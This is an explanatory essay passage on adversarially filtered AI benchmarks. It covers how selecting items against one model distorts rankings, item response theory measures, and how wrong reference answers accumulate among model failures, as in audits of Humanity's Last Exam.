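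Selecting items against a model can remove artefacts from a test, but it can also remove whole skills. If the adversary handles negation perfectly, no item will remain in the test because of negation, and a new model that handles it badly will lose no points for it. In the example above, C makes 95 of its 100 mistakes on the 950 discarded items.

Adversarial NLI fits this worry, though it doesn't prove it, since XLNet overtook RoBERTa only on the rounds in which RoBERTa was the adversary.

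Bowman and Dahl see more promise in adversarial competitions, which compare how hard it is to collect valid failures for each of several systems. Writers search for each system's failures separately, so no system benefits from having different weaknesses from the others. If the writers produced ordinary items, they would need about 20 to find each failure for A or B and 10 for C, which would rank the three systems correctly. Bowman and Dahl suggest holding such competitions occasionally and using an ordinary benchmark in between.

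### Eighteen adversaries and four datasets

Whether real rankings change this much depends on how real models' errors overlap. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* by filtering the same datasets against 18 models. The datasets were SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. The models ranged from a small one trained on a million words, which scored 60% on MultiNLI, to a large version of DeBERTa, which scored 91%.

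The researchers adapted the filtering algorithm of Le Bras and colleagues to remove test items without training on them. The adversary first learns the task from part of the training data and converts every item into a list of numbers. The algorithm's simple classifiers, trained only on training items, then predict the labels from these numbers. In each round, the algorithm removes the test items that a large enough share of the classifiers get right, along with the most predictable training items.

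In most cases, the first round alone removed more than half of the test items. Phang and colleagues then tested all 18 models on the remaining items, using copies trained separately on the full training data.

Filtering with stronger adversary models made the tests harder. Most models scored between 80 and 90% on the full MultiNLI test, but after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa model, none scored above 45%, when guessing would give about 33%. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, most models stayed well above chance even after the strictest filtering.

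The ranking of the models depended on which adversary was used to filter the items, even excluding cases where the adversary was related to the model being tested. On SNLI and MultiNLI, strong adversaries changed the ranking greatly. On the two tests of common sense, better models still tended to rank higher, but their exact positions changed from one adversary to the next.

The weakest models even did slightly better on three of the datasets as the adversaries became stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models get some items right that strong models get wrong. Filtering with a strong model keeps those items, which filtering with a weak one would remove.

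A model also tended to drop several places in the ranking when the questions were chosen against it. This happened to nearly every model except the weakest, which were already near the bottom, and no model rose. On SNLI and MultiNLI, filtering with stronger adversaries also left items on which the original annotators had agreed less, so comparisons between models depended on the most disputed labels.

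### Noise or bias?

Phang and colleagues suggest that the order may instead be unstable because the test is too hard. If every model is close to guessing, small differences in luck will change the ranking, and this would happen with any very hard test, however its questions were chosen.

A rough calculation supports them. Suppose that 1,000 items remain and a model's true accuracy is 40%. The standard error of its score is

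√(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000) ≈ 1.5 percentage points

On the filtered NLI tests, the 18 models scored between about 35 and 45%. If their scores were evenly spaced over that range, adjacent models would be only 0.6 points apart, so chance alone could reverse the order of many adjacent pairs.

Luck is a weaker explanation for the adversary's own fall. Random reshuffling would lower the models at the top of the list, since they can't rise, but it should raise those in the middle about as often as it lowers them. None rose when the questions were chosen against them, so the filter probably put them at a disadvantage.

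The researchers also trained their models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on Adversarial NLI, whose questions people had written against a model. On round 1, about half of the models were at chance and the stronger ones were clearly above it. On rounds 2 and 3, only the largest DeBERTa models beat chance, and RoBERTa-Large, the model the questions were written against, was markedly below it. On AdversarialQA, a question-answering dataset written against three different models, questions written against stronger models were again harder for all the models tested.

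Stronger models still tended to score higher on these tests, so human writers may distort the ranking less than filtering does. But only two of the 18 models had served as adversaries for the writers, and neither was among the strongest, so Phang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about adversarial data collection. They advise researchers to test a wide range of models and not to use the adversary's own score to measure how hard a dataset is.

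They also suggest filtering with several adversaries at once. This should stop any one model's quirks from deciding the result, but it wouldn't remove disputed labels. It may not fully remove the bias either, since M-GATE's panel of five models still put some related models at a disadvantage.

### Hard items and items that separate models

Hard items are useful in a ranking test because an item that every model gets right doesn't help to rank them. They also allow the test to be much smaller. Going from 80 to 81% accuracy and going from 98 to 98.1% both remove a twentieth of a model's errors, but Bowman and Dahl note that a test needs about 100 times as many items to detect the second change reliably.

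But difficulty alone isn't enough, because an item that defeats every model is as useless for ranking as one that defeats none. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, treats difficulty and the power to separate test-takers as different properties. Its two-parameter version gives the chance that a test-taker answers an item correctly as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 1 and two models have abilities of 0.5 and 1.5. If *a* is 2, their chances are 27% and 73%, so the item separates them well. If *a* is 0.5, their chances are 44% and 56%, although the item is just as difficult.

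Researchers estimate these values from a table of which models answered which items correctly, by finding the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that fit it best. If strong models fail an item that weak ones get right, the best-fitting curve can't rise steeply, so the item's discrimination will be low. Selecting items because one strong model failed them will probably include more such items.

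Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, applied the method to 29 test sets. They used 18 models at five stages of training each, which gave 90 answers per item, and added a third parameter for lucky guesses. They then measured how steep each item's curve was at the ability of the best model. Without the guessing parameter, that slope is

slope = *a* × p × (1 − p)

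When *a* is 2, the slope is 0.5 if the best model has a 50% chance of success and 0.02 if it has a 99% chance. A steep slope means a slightly better model would do noticeably better on the item.

By this measure, Quoref, HellaSwag, and MC-TACO were the best sets for separating strong models. Quoref tests whether a reader can keep track of who or what a passage refers to, HellaSwag is a harder successor to SWAG, and MC-TACO asks about the timing of events. SNLI and MultiNLI were largely saturated.

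Adversarially built sets had mixed results. HellaSwag, built with adversarial filtering, was among the three best sets. WinoGrande, a large set of Winograd-style questions also built with adversarial filtering, was hard for all the models and had relatively low discrimination. Most items in Adversarial NLI were hard, with only moderate discrimination. This may be partly because RoBERTa-Large, the adversary in two of its three rounds, was one of the two best models in the study. It would have failed many items there that weaker models got right.

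To check whether the method could predict which sets would separate better models, Vania and colleagues repeated the analysis without their strongest models. The results for the 29 sets barely changed, with a correlation of 0.955. But they didn't examine whether the sets test the skills they are meant to test, and a set can separate models sharply by a different ability.

These ratings also go out of date. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed 12 language models on 11 benchmarks and found that HellaSwag had become comparatively easy. The hardest items in the benchmarks rarely had a difficulty above 1, while the best models had abilities well above 3. Those models included DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

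Items that favour weaker models also occur in ordinary benchmarks. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, looked for questions that a larger model failed and a smaller one from the same family answered correctly. They turned the share of such reversals into a quality score:

score = e^(−12 × share of reversals)

ARC, a set of school science questions, scored 0.87, which implies reversals in about 1% of comparisons. SocialIQA scored 0.23, which implies about 12%. Filtering SocialIQA against a large model would keep many of the questions that produce those reversals and discard many that the large model handles well. This may help explain why the ranking of models on SocialIQA changed with the adversary in Phang's experiment.

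### Asking that people succeed where models fail

Another approach is to judge items by comparing models as a group with people, instead of by one model's failures. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, proposed a measure of this kind, AdvScore. They fit the two-parameter formula to answers from both people and models, then compare the above-average members of each group. For each item,

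AdvScore = margin × (1 + κ) / (1 + δ)

The margin is the skilled people's chance of success minus the skilled models', so it is negative if the models do better. The penalty, δ, is larger when the formula gives expert people very different chances of success, which may mean the question is badly written. The bonus, κ, is larger for questions with high discrimination.

Sung and colleagues illustrate the need for such a measure with the question "What is a capital of Georgia?" The answer could be Atlanta or Tbilisi, so even people who know both may get it wrong. "Who founded Tbilisi?" is a fair question, and people who know more are more likely to answer it correctly. But the two questions might have the same success rate, so that rate alone can't distinguish them.

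They compared four datasets, using ten models for each:

| Dataset | Margin | κ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

Bamboogle's builders designed it to be adversarial, but most of its questions were of one type, for example asking for the capital of the second-largest US state by area. By 2024, models answered them better than people did. When Sung and colleagues recalculated AdvScore for each year from 2020, the scores for Bamboogle and FM2, a fact-checking dataset, were negative from 2022 onward. TrickMe started as the most adversarial of the four datasets but declined sharply, while AdvQA declined least. However, Sung and colleagues built AdvQA themselves and used AdvScore to reward its writers, which partly explains why it ranked first.

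AdvScore guards against items that are hard only because they are unclear, and it makes one model's quirks less important. It doesn't guarantee that a dataset will rank models well. To calculate κ, Sung and colleagues add up the information an item provides over every possible level of ability. For the two-parameter formula, this sum equals the discrimination *a*, so

κ = 1 − e^(−*a*)

The bonus no longer depends on difficulty, so an item so hard that every model fails it can still earn the full bonus because it separates experts from other people. Such an item can show that models fall short of people, but it doesn't help decide which of two models is better.

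### TruthfulQA and the largest GPT-3

The choice of questions can affect a scientific conclusion as well as a leaderboard. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) reported in *TruthfulQA* that larger language models tended to be less truthful. They had written 817 questions that some people would answer with a popular misconception, such as "What happens if you smash a mirror?" The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues argued that larger models are better at imitating what people write, including falsehoods.

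But they had used the same GPT-3 model to choose some of the questions. They tested their first questions on it and dropped the ones it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used this experience to write another 380, which they didn't test on the model. The largest model might therefore have come last because they had chosen questions against it.

The published scores allow a check. If a model's average truth score is known for all 817 questions and for the 380 untried ones, its score on the filtered questions is

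filtered = (817 × all − 380 × untried) / 437

| Model | All questions | Untried questions | Filtered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 0.330 | 0.378 | 0.288 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 0.309 | 0.316 | 0.303 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 0.236 | 0.258 | 0.217 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion (adversary) | 0.209 | 0.284 | 0.144 |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 0.261 | 0.287 | 0.238 |

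Selection clearly lowered the adversary's score, which was only half as high on the filtered questions as on the untried ones. No other model in the table has nearly so large a gap. Selection also changed the ranking, since the largest GPT-3 scores higher than the next largest on the untried questions but lower overall.

The main trend holds on the untried questions, where the smallest GPT-3 beats the largest by 0.09, compared with 0.12 on the full set. Selection therefore accounts for less than a quarter of the difference. GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which come from a different developer and weren't used in the filtering, show a similar decline. This evidence isn't fully independent, because the authors wrote the untried questions after learning what fooled GPT-3, and GPT-J was trained on similar text.

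Lin and colleagues therefore ran two more checks. In one, they changed up to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, for example by asking where chocolate chip cookies, rather than fortune cookies, originated. Larger models did better on these, so the form of the questions didn't explain their errors on the originals. In the other, they reworded the questions, and the larger models still did worse. They acknowledge that subtler weaknesses, related more to meaning than to wording, are harder to rule out.

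The definition of truthfulness probably matters more to the result than the filtering does. An answer counted as truthful if it contained nothing false, even if it was useless. For example, the smallest GPT-3 answered the question about the mirror with "You smash a mirror." The largest GPT-3 made more false claims than the smallest, but it ranks higher if answers also have to be informative. It gave true and informative answers to 18.2% of the questions, compared with 14.2% for the smallest.

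The trend didn't last either. Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Among the largest versions, scores on a multiple-choice form of the test rose slowly with size.

### Evidence that could settle the matter

As TruthfulQA suggests, finding out whether an adversarial test ranks models fairly requires comparing it with questions that measure the same ability but were not chosen using any model's answers. Psychologists call agreement between tests of the same ability convergent validity. They also expect a test to agree less with tests of other abilities, which they call discriminant validity.

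Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, examined how closely benchmarks agreed in their rankings, using the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with each other, but they often agreed just as closely with knowledge benchmarks. Many safety benchmarks agreed only weakly with each other, even when they were supposed to measure the same thing. Benchmarks with the same answer format also tended to give similar rankings. Sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as measuring the same ability did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

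An adversarial test could therefore rank models similarly to an ordinary one just because both are multiple-choice, or because some models are better at nearly everything. A fair comparison would keep the format the same and include many models of similar overall ability. The best unselected test would again be a random sample of all the questions the same writers produced.

Perfect agreement is too much to ask, since ordinary benchmarks don't achieve it either. Qian and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau:

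τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Their 15 benchmarks had average values between 0.52 and 0.79 when compared with others in the same field, so two benchmarks put roughly 76 to 90% of pairs of models in the same order. An adversarial test that agreed with other benchmarks this often would rank models about as well as the benchmarks people already use.

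If the agreement were lower, researchers could check whether noise was the cause by randomly splitting the adversarial test into two halves and ranking the models on each. Different rankings would mean that the test was too small or the scores were too close to chance. If the two rankings matched each other but not the ranking from the unselected test, the selection would be changing the order systematically. Repeating the comparison with a different adversary would show whether the change depends on the choice of adversary, as it did in Phang's experiment.

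Desai and colleagues also used an item-by-item method. They fitted one set of model abilities to the answers on two benchmarks together, then a separate set for each benchmark, and compared how well the two versions predicted held-back answers. Separate abilities helped most when one benchmark rewarded models for refusing harmful requests and the other penalised them for refusing harmless ones. Researchers could apply the same method to adversarial and ordinary items. If separate abilities predicted answers much better, a model's rank on one kind of item would be a poor guide to its rank on the other.

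If the adversarial and ordinary tests rank models differently, either test could be at fault. Desai and colleagues point out that few benchmarks, if any, have been validated, so there is no trusted standard to compare with. BERT's high score on MultiNLI, for example, came partly from the shortcuts that HANS exposed. If an adversarial test ranks such a model lower than MultiNLI does, the adversarial ranking may be the better one. The comparison should therefore include a third test, made of controlled items that were chosen without looking at models' answers and on which the known shortcuts fail. If the adversarial ranking agreed with that test more closely than the ordinary ranking did, selecting questions adversarially would have improved the comparison between models.

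## Whether the questions left over are hard or wrongly marked

A model can fail an item because it made a mistake or because the item's label is wrong. A few wrong labels hardly affect an ordinary benchmark, but they make up a larger share of a benchmark that keeps only the items a model failed.

### Why failures collect wrong labels

Suppose people write 1,000 items with two possible answers each and mislabel 20 of them. A model that gives the truly correct answer 95% of the time will be right on 19 of the mislabelled items, and those answers will count as failures. It will also make 49 real mistakes on the other 980 items, so 28% of its 68 apparent failures will come from wrong labels. For a model that is truly right 99% of the time, the share would be 67% of about 30 apparent failures.

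If *m* is the share of all items with a wrong label and *a* is the model's true accuracy, then

mislabelled share of failures = *ma* / (*ma* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *a*))

| True accuracy | Apparent failures | Mislabelled items among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 404 | 12 | 3% |
| 90% | 116 | 18 | 16% |
| 95% | 68 | 19 | 28% |
| 98% | 39 | 20 | 50% |
| 99% | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 100% |

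Wrong labels account for half of a model's apparent failures when the model makes mistakes as rarely as the labellers do, and would account for all of them if the model were perfect.

The calculation assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of the labellers'. If the model makes the same mistake as the labellers, its answer will match the wrong label and the item won't count as a failure. A model that was right on only half of the mislabelled items and 95% of the rest would have 59 apparent failures, of which 17% would be mislabelled. The mislabelled share is slightly higher for open-ended questions, because a mistaken answer seldom matches a mistaken label, so nearly all 20 mislabelled items count as failures.

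Human checking therefore has to improve along with the models. Suppose that checkers remove 90% of the mislabelled items among a model's failures and never reject a correctly labelled one. About 4% of the remaining items would still be mislabelled for the 95% model, and 17% for the 99% model. Checkers would have to catch 98% of the wrong labels to bring the second figure down to 4%. The items that defeat a better model are also likely to be harder to check.

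Adversarial NLI shows signs of this, since verifiers confirmed a smaller share of the apparent errors when the adversaries were stronger. Phang and colleagues also found that filtering the NLI datasets with stronger models left items on which annotators had agreed less.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the best-known recent benchmark with this kind of selection. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, collected its 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, on subjects from mathematics to ancient languages (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025).

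Contributors submitted a question, a reference answer and an explanation. Leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, then tried to answer the question. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed it, but a multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess. Contributors of the best questions shared $500,000 in prizes.

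Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly. These questions went to human reviewers with graduate degrees in relevant fields, who helped contributors improve them and then chose the final set with the organisers. But the organisers didn't expect reviewers to verify an explanation in full if that would take more than five minutes, which is often too little time for a question meant to be too hard for every leading model.

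A low rate of wrong reference answers among the attempts could have become a high one among the questions that reached the reviewers. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong reference answer and the models "failed" all of these, they would account for 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers, or 16%. Many attempts were probably new versions of the same question, so this calculation only illustrates the effect.

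The first published scores on Humanity's Last Exam ranged from 2.7 to 13.4%. They were bound to be low, because the questions had been selected partly for being ones that several of the tested models got wrong. In 2026, Artificial Analysis's page *Humanity's Last Exam* listed Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%. Wrong reference answers can't explain that rise, but they may account for a good part of what the models still miss.

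### How many of the questions are faulty?

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, audited the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It combined human review with AI analysis and compared the reference answers with published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse found about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading. It also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

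Phan and colleagues had already paid people to report errors in HLE and recruited university students to work through a sample of its questions in full. After these corrections, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the reference answers. In response to FutureHouse, they also had several experts review questions in biology, chemistry and health, and estimated the disagreement there at 18%.

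Much of the gap between 18 and 29% may come from the counting rule. When Phan and colleagues counted every question to which at least one expert objected, their own figure rose to 25%. They prefer a consensus, because one reviewer sometimes knew of an old paper or a basic concept that confirmed an answer others had doubted. Counting single objections does inflate the figure. If each of three experts wrongly objects to 5% of sound questions, at least one will object to

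1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

of them. But a consensus can also miss a real fault that only one of the experts knows enough to see.

The physics questions have faults as well. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) studied how well AI models check each other's reasoning. They started with 228 physics questions and removed those with pictures, those with multiple-choice answers and those that only tested recall. They then examined 99 questions closely, found 16 with reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible, and reported these to the organisers.

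The 16 don't include every fault. Yeadon and colleagues dropped 11 of the 90 questions intended for their main study because they were contradictory, too vague or open to several answers. One of the dropped questions, about metal fatigue, required a value for the maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer was based on ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice. Of the 79 questions they kept, 14 needed a corrected answer. In total, 25 of the 90 questions, or 28%, were unusable as published.

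Only one of these audits, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered the whole benchmark. The whole team works for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Outside experts judged each question and answer, and several models attempted each question eight times to help flag suspicious cases. Alibaba's reviewers then approved 668 questions unchanged. For the rest, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs and a final reviewer chose or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remained uncertain because experts disagreed or lacked the specialised knowledge to settle them.

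It would be wrong to conclude that only 668 of the 2,500 questions were sound. Many revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many revisions did matter. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 percentage points on questions whose wording or answer had changed and 9.95 points on the full set. If its scores on the other questions stayed the same, then

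share of questions that changed = 9.95 / 38.0 ≈ 26%

Four of the other six models in the results give almost exactly the same figure.

| Audit | Questions | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | Answers that conflict with published research | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | Sample of all subjects | Expert disagreement with the answer | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | The same, by consensus | 18% |
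| Yeadon and colleagues | 99 physics questions | Wrong or unphysical answers | 16% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All subjects, without pictures | Changes to the question or answer | About 26% |

As scores rise, faulty questions can account for a larger share of a model's misses. Claude Fable 5 apparently missed 44.5% of the questions. If 15.4% of all the questions are faulty and the model missed every one of them, they account for about a third of its misses. If 26% are faulty, they account for more than half. The best model in the first results missed 86.6% of the questions, so under the same assumptions faulty questions account for 18% or 30% of its misses.

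The results on the repaired questions also support the idea that easier questions got into the exam because their marked answers were wrong. All seven models scored 8–20% on these questions before the repairs and 43–52% afterwards, when every model did better on them than on the full set. If the questions had been in the exam because they were unusually hard, the models should have done worse on them. The repair process may have contributed to the higher scores, though, because Zhai and colleagues used models to suggest corrections, which could have drawn some of the new answers towards those that models tend to produce.

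The corrections changed the scores more than the ranking. On the full set, they broke a tie but otherwise left the seven models in the same order. Some gaps narrowed, such as the one between Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2, which trailed by 5.1 points before the corrections and 1.8 after.

### Re-grading the physics questions that a model failed

Ansari and colleagues started with one model's failures on HLE. They gave GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of the 202 physics questions without pictures, stopping when an answer was marked correct. It failed all five attempts on 98 of them. Physics PhD students then reviewed these failures and attributed 86 to a faulty question or reference answer, 4 to the grading program and only 8 to the model.

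Some of the faults are beyond dispute. One question asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle between two stars as an observer sees them. The reference answer was −√2, but 1 − cos θ is never negative, so the ratio can't be either. The model had given the correct answer, 2 − √2.

After the researchers removed the 86 questions judged faulty, the model's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The rise alone doesn't show that they were faulty, because removing 86 sound questions that the model had failed would have raised the score just as much. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 96 correct answers, and 96 out of the remaining 116 would be 82%. The result therefore depends on the reviewers' judgement, and they often disagreed. Two people reviewed 84 of the 98 questions, and they chose different explanations for 24 of them. For 13 of those, one blamed the question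 and the other blamed the model. A third review settled each disagreement.

The removal also favoured the model. GPT-5.6-Sol had answered 104 of the 116 remaining questions correctly at least once, and nobody reviewed those 104. This selection is the reverse of adversarial filtering, and it makes the new score too high as an estimate of how the model would do if experts repaired all 202 questions.

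CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 expert-written questions about condensed matter theory, provides better evidence. Experts reviewed every question, including those the model had got right, and found faults in 30. They repaired 29 and removed the one they couldn't repair. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, which is too large a rise to come from removing one question.

On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, the same model had scored 32.3%. CritPt's official answers aren't public, so specialists worked out their own for 56 of the 70 problems. Against these answers, the model scored 82.6% with the original wording of the problems. The specialists then repaired 19 problems and removed two, which raised the score to 87.5%. In one problem, they had to specify which of two common ways of writing a particle's spin to use, because the resulting energies differ by a factor of four.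 Ansari and colleagues point out that Anthropic had separately obtained corrections to 31 of the problems and measured 88.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 on its corrected version. The agreement is reassuring, although the two teams used different models and procedures.

The same doubt arises with tests that weren't built by selecting questions a model had failed. GPT-5.6-Sol, given one attempt at each of 100 randomly sampled questions from UGPhysics, a benchmark of undergraduate physics exercises, apparently failed 22. Reviewers traced 18 of these failures to faulty benchmark questions, 3 to grading and 1 to the model. If an adversarial test kept only the 22 failed questions, the 18 faulty ones would make up 82% of it, compared with 18% of the original sample.

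Some of the questions left over are hard, however. Ansari and colleagues looked at 45 questions, across all six of their benchmarks, that the model still got right in fewer than two of four attempts after the corrections. In one, it correctly worked out three factors, 48, 16 and 128. The question asked for their sum, but in all four attempts the model added their reciprocals instead. In another, a projectile explodes in the air, and the model reasoned about the centre of mass of the fragments' landing points. That doesn't work without a further assumption, because the fragments can land at different times.

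### Checking answers without being told them

Reviewers who already know the reference answer may look for reasons to accept it. Yeadon and colleagues tested for this effect in seven AI models by giving them worked solutions to HLE physics questions and asking them to find any errors. When the researchers told the models that a wrong answer was known to be correct, the share of sound solutions that the models called faulty rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of these additional false reports, the models blamed a step in the reasoning. When the researchers instead told them that a faulty solution's wrong answer was correct, the share of faulty solutions they caught fell by 66 points.

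People may be less suggestible, but many audits also use AI models to help with reviewing. In the HLE physics audit, the PhD students saw the reference answer, GPT-5.6-Sol's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI model. If that review agreed with GPT-5.6-Sol's answer, it could have made the students too ready to judge the question faulty.

Blind review avoids this by having experts solve the question before they see anyone else's answer. The specialists who reviewed CritPt had to work this way because they had no official answers to read. The students who worked through a sample of HLE for its makers also solved the questions in full. If an expert's answer differs from the reference, a second person can compare the two without knowing which is which. The difference alone doesn't show the reference is wrong, because experts also make mistakes on hard questions.

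The main drawback is that solving a research-level problem takes far longer than reading a solution, and few people may be able to do it. Ansari and colleagues left out 14 CritPt problems because they lacked experts in the right subfields.

Wrong labels are concentrated among a strong model's failures. This spoils an adversarial test, but it lets reviewers save effort by checking those failures first. In the example with 1,000 items, checking the 68 that the 95% model failed would uncover 19 of the 20 wrong labels. Models' stated confidence may be another clue. Zhai and colleagues found that it rose by 2 to 11 points, depending on the model, when they repaired a faulty question.

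If reviewers check only the items a model failed, removing or re-marking an item can only raise the model's score, even when the reviewers are mistaken. They should therefore also receive a random sample of items the model passed, without being told which ones it passed. If they call many of those faulty too, either the benchmark has problems that the failures didn't reveal or the reviewers are too strict.

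### Repairing, removing or separating disputed items

Repairing a question keeps its subject in the benchmark but may replace one debatable answer with another. One HLE question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. It asked what share of the draft the second model should accept if the two are identical. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics chips can round the same calculation differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who ran the check on real hardware might still prefer the original. The revised question is sound only if its wording makes clear that it is about the theory.

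Removing disputed questions is simpler, but it changes what the benchmark covers. Among the HLE questions that Zhai and colleagues didn't approve at once, over 92% of the problem statements in mathematics and in biology and medicine were valid. In physics, engineering and the humanities, only 22 to 30% were valid, and most of the others were uncertain rather than wrong. A version without the uncertain questions would therefore lean towards subjects where experts can settle the answer. It would probably also lose some of the hardest questions, because few experts can check them.

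Zhai and colleagues instead publish the 689 uncertain questions as a separate group, and record for each the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. Scoring this group separately shows how much a model's overall score depends on it. Suppose a model answers half of the other 1,811 questions correctly. Its score on all 2,500 would be 36% if it got every uncertain question wrong and 64% if it got every one right. A claim that holds across that whole range doesn't depend on how the disputes are settled. The builder of an adversarial test should set such questions aside before comparing models, because they are the questions where a correct answer is most likely to be marked wrong.

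The makers of HLE have announced a version called HLE-Rolling, which they plan to update with corrections and new questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* already lists the original HLE among its legacy evaluations and includes a version called HLE-Diamond in the firm's main index. With several versions in use, a score means little without the version's name. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 40.4% on the original questions and 48.2% on HLE-Verified.
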